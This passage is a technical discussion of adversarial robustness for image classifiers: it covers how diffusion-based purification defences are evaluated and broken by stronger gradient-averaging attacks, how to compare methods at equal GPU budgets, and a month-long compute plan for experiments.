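That comparison is misleading because the attack was weaker relative to the defence. When the attack took 200 steps instead of 20 and averaged 20 gradients at each step, the improved DiffPure fell from 62.11% to 55.76%. A similar drop would put the EDM purifier at about 63%. Liu and colleagues also tested only 1,024 images because the attack is slow, so the margin of error is about three points either way. On ImageNet, the stronger attack took about a week on eight RTX 4090 cards for 1,024 images.

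Randomness provides much of the protection. A DDPM purifier's robust accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80% when the attacker knew the random numbers it would use. The higher figure would be more relevant if a company kept the random numbers secret, but an attacker who can submit the same image many times needs only one draw for which the defense fails. ADDT improved the scores even when the attacker knew the random numbers, so part of its benefit is real purification.

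The same problem affects an approach that needs less computing, which trains a small classifier on the frozen activations of a diffusion model. Its published robust accuracy was 46.0%, but Huang and colleagues reduced this to 17.3% with an attack that averages gradients over the random noise. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose predictions involve randomness, so it can't be used to compare either approach with adversarial training.

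### Comparing methods at an equal budget

A method that needs little computing can look good because its baseline got even less. In the fairest test, both methods get the same number of GPU-hours, including the time spent choosing settings. If a method adds 4% to the training time, the baseline should get 416 epochs instead of 400. If a method halves the time per epoch, it should get twice as many epochs.

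The size of the time saving could decide whether selective attacks are useful. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 million images, tripling the training of a WRN-28-10 from 400 to 1,200 epochs added 2.6 points. If the time saving is as large as the pass count suggests, attacking a quarter of the images could lose up to about 2.6 points at the same number of epochs and still break even. If the speedup is only 1.3 times, as measured on CIFAR-10, there is far less room for a loss.

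Anyone who modifies the 2024 record network builds on about 20,700 A100-hours of computing done by others. This is a sensible use of a public release, but the result should be compared with other modifications of the same network, not with networks trained from scratch.

### Four GPUs for a month

Four A100s running for 30 days provide 2,880 A100-hours. A group could use them to test whether attacking a quarter of each batch works with 20 million generated images:

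| Work | Runs | A100-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings for the new method, tested with PGD only | 4 | 92 | 368 |
| Main comparison at the cost of 400 epochs, three runs of each method | 6 | 102 | 612 |
| Longer comparison at the cost of 1,600 epochs, two runs of each method | 4 | 378 | 1,512 |
| Designing a stronger attack, crashes and repeats | | | 388 |
| Total | | | 2,880 |

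The second and third rows include AutoAttack. If repeated runs vary as little as Wang and colleagues found, the main comparison can detect a difference of about 0.3 points. The longer comparison shows whether the difference lasts after more training. The same plan works for the diffusion teacher or a pruned pool. For the teacher, the most useful result would be a baseline trained on the same machines, while the baseline for a pruned pool should be a random pool of the same size.

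Alternatively, the group could spend almost the whole month retraining the 2023 record network without changes. That would take about 2,710 A100-hours, including the final test, and four 40 GB cards would have to process each batch in two parts. It would be an independent replication, which nobody seems to have published, but one crash near the end could leave the group without a result.

A month isn't enough to show that a new method improves the WRN-70-16 record, because two runs with the method and two without would take nearly four months on the same cards. Repeating the 2024 record would take about seven months, and testing the scaling laws at 10²² FLOPs would take more than three years.

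Four V100s running for a month provide the equivalent of about 990 A100-hours, just enough for the first two rows of the plan. If four H100s can train a ViT-B/2 at two minutes per epoch, a 2,000-epoch run would take 67 hours, and three runs with a new method plus three without would take about 17 days, not counting testing. A group could then compare methods at 71% to 72% robust accuracy, above the 2023 record, with enough repeats to tell a gain from chance.
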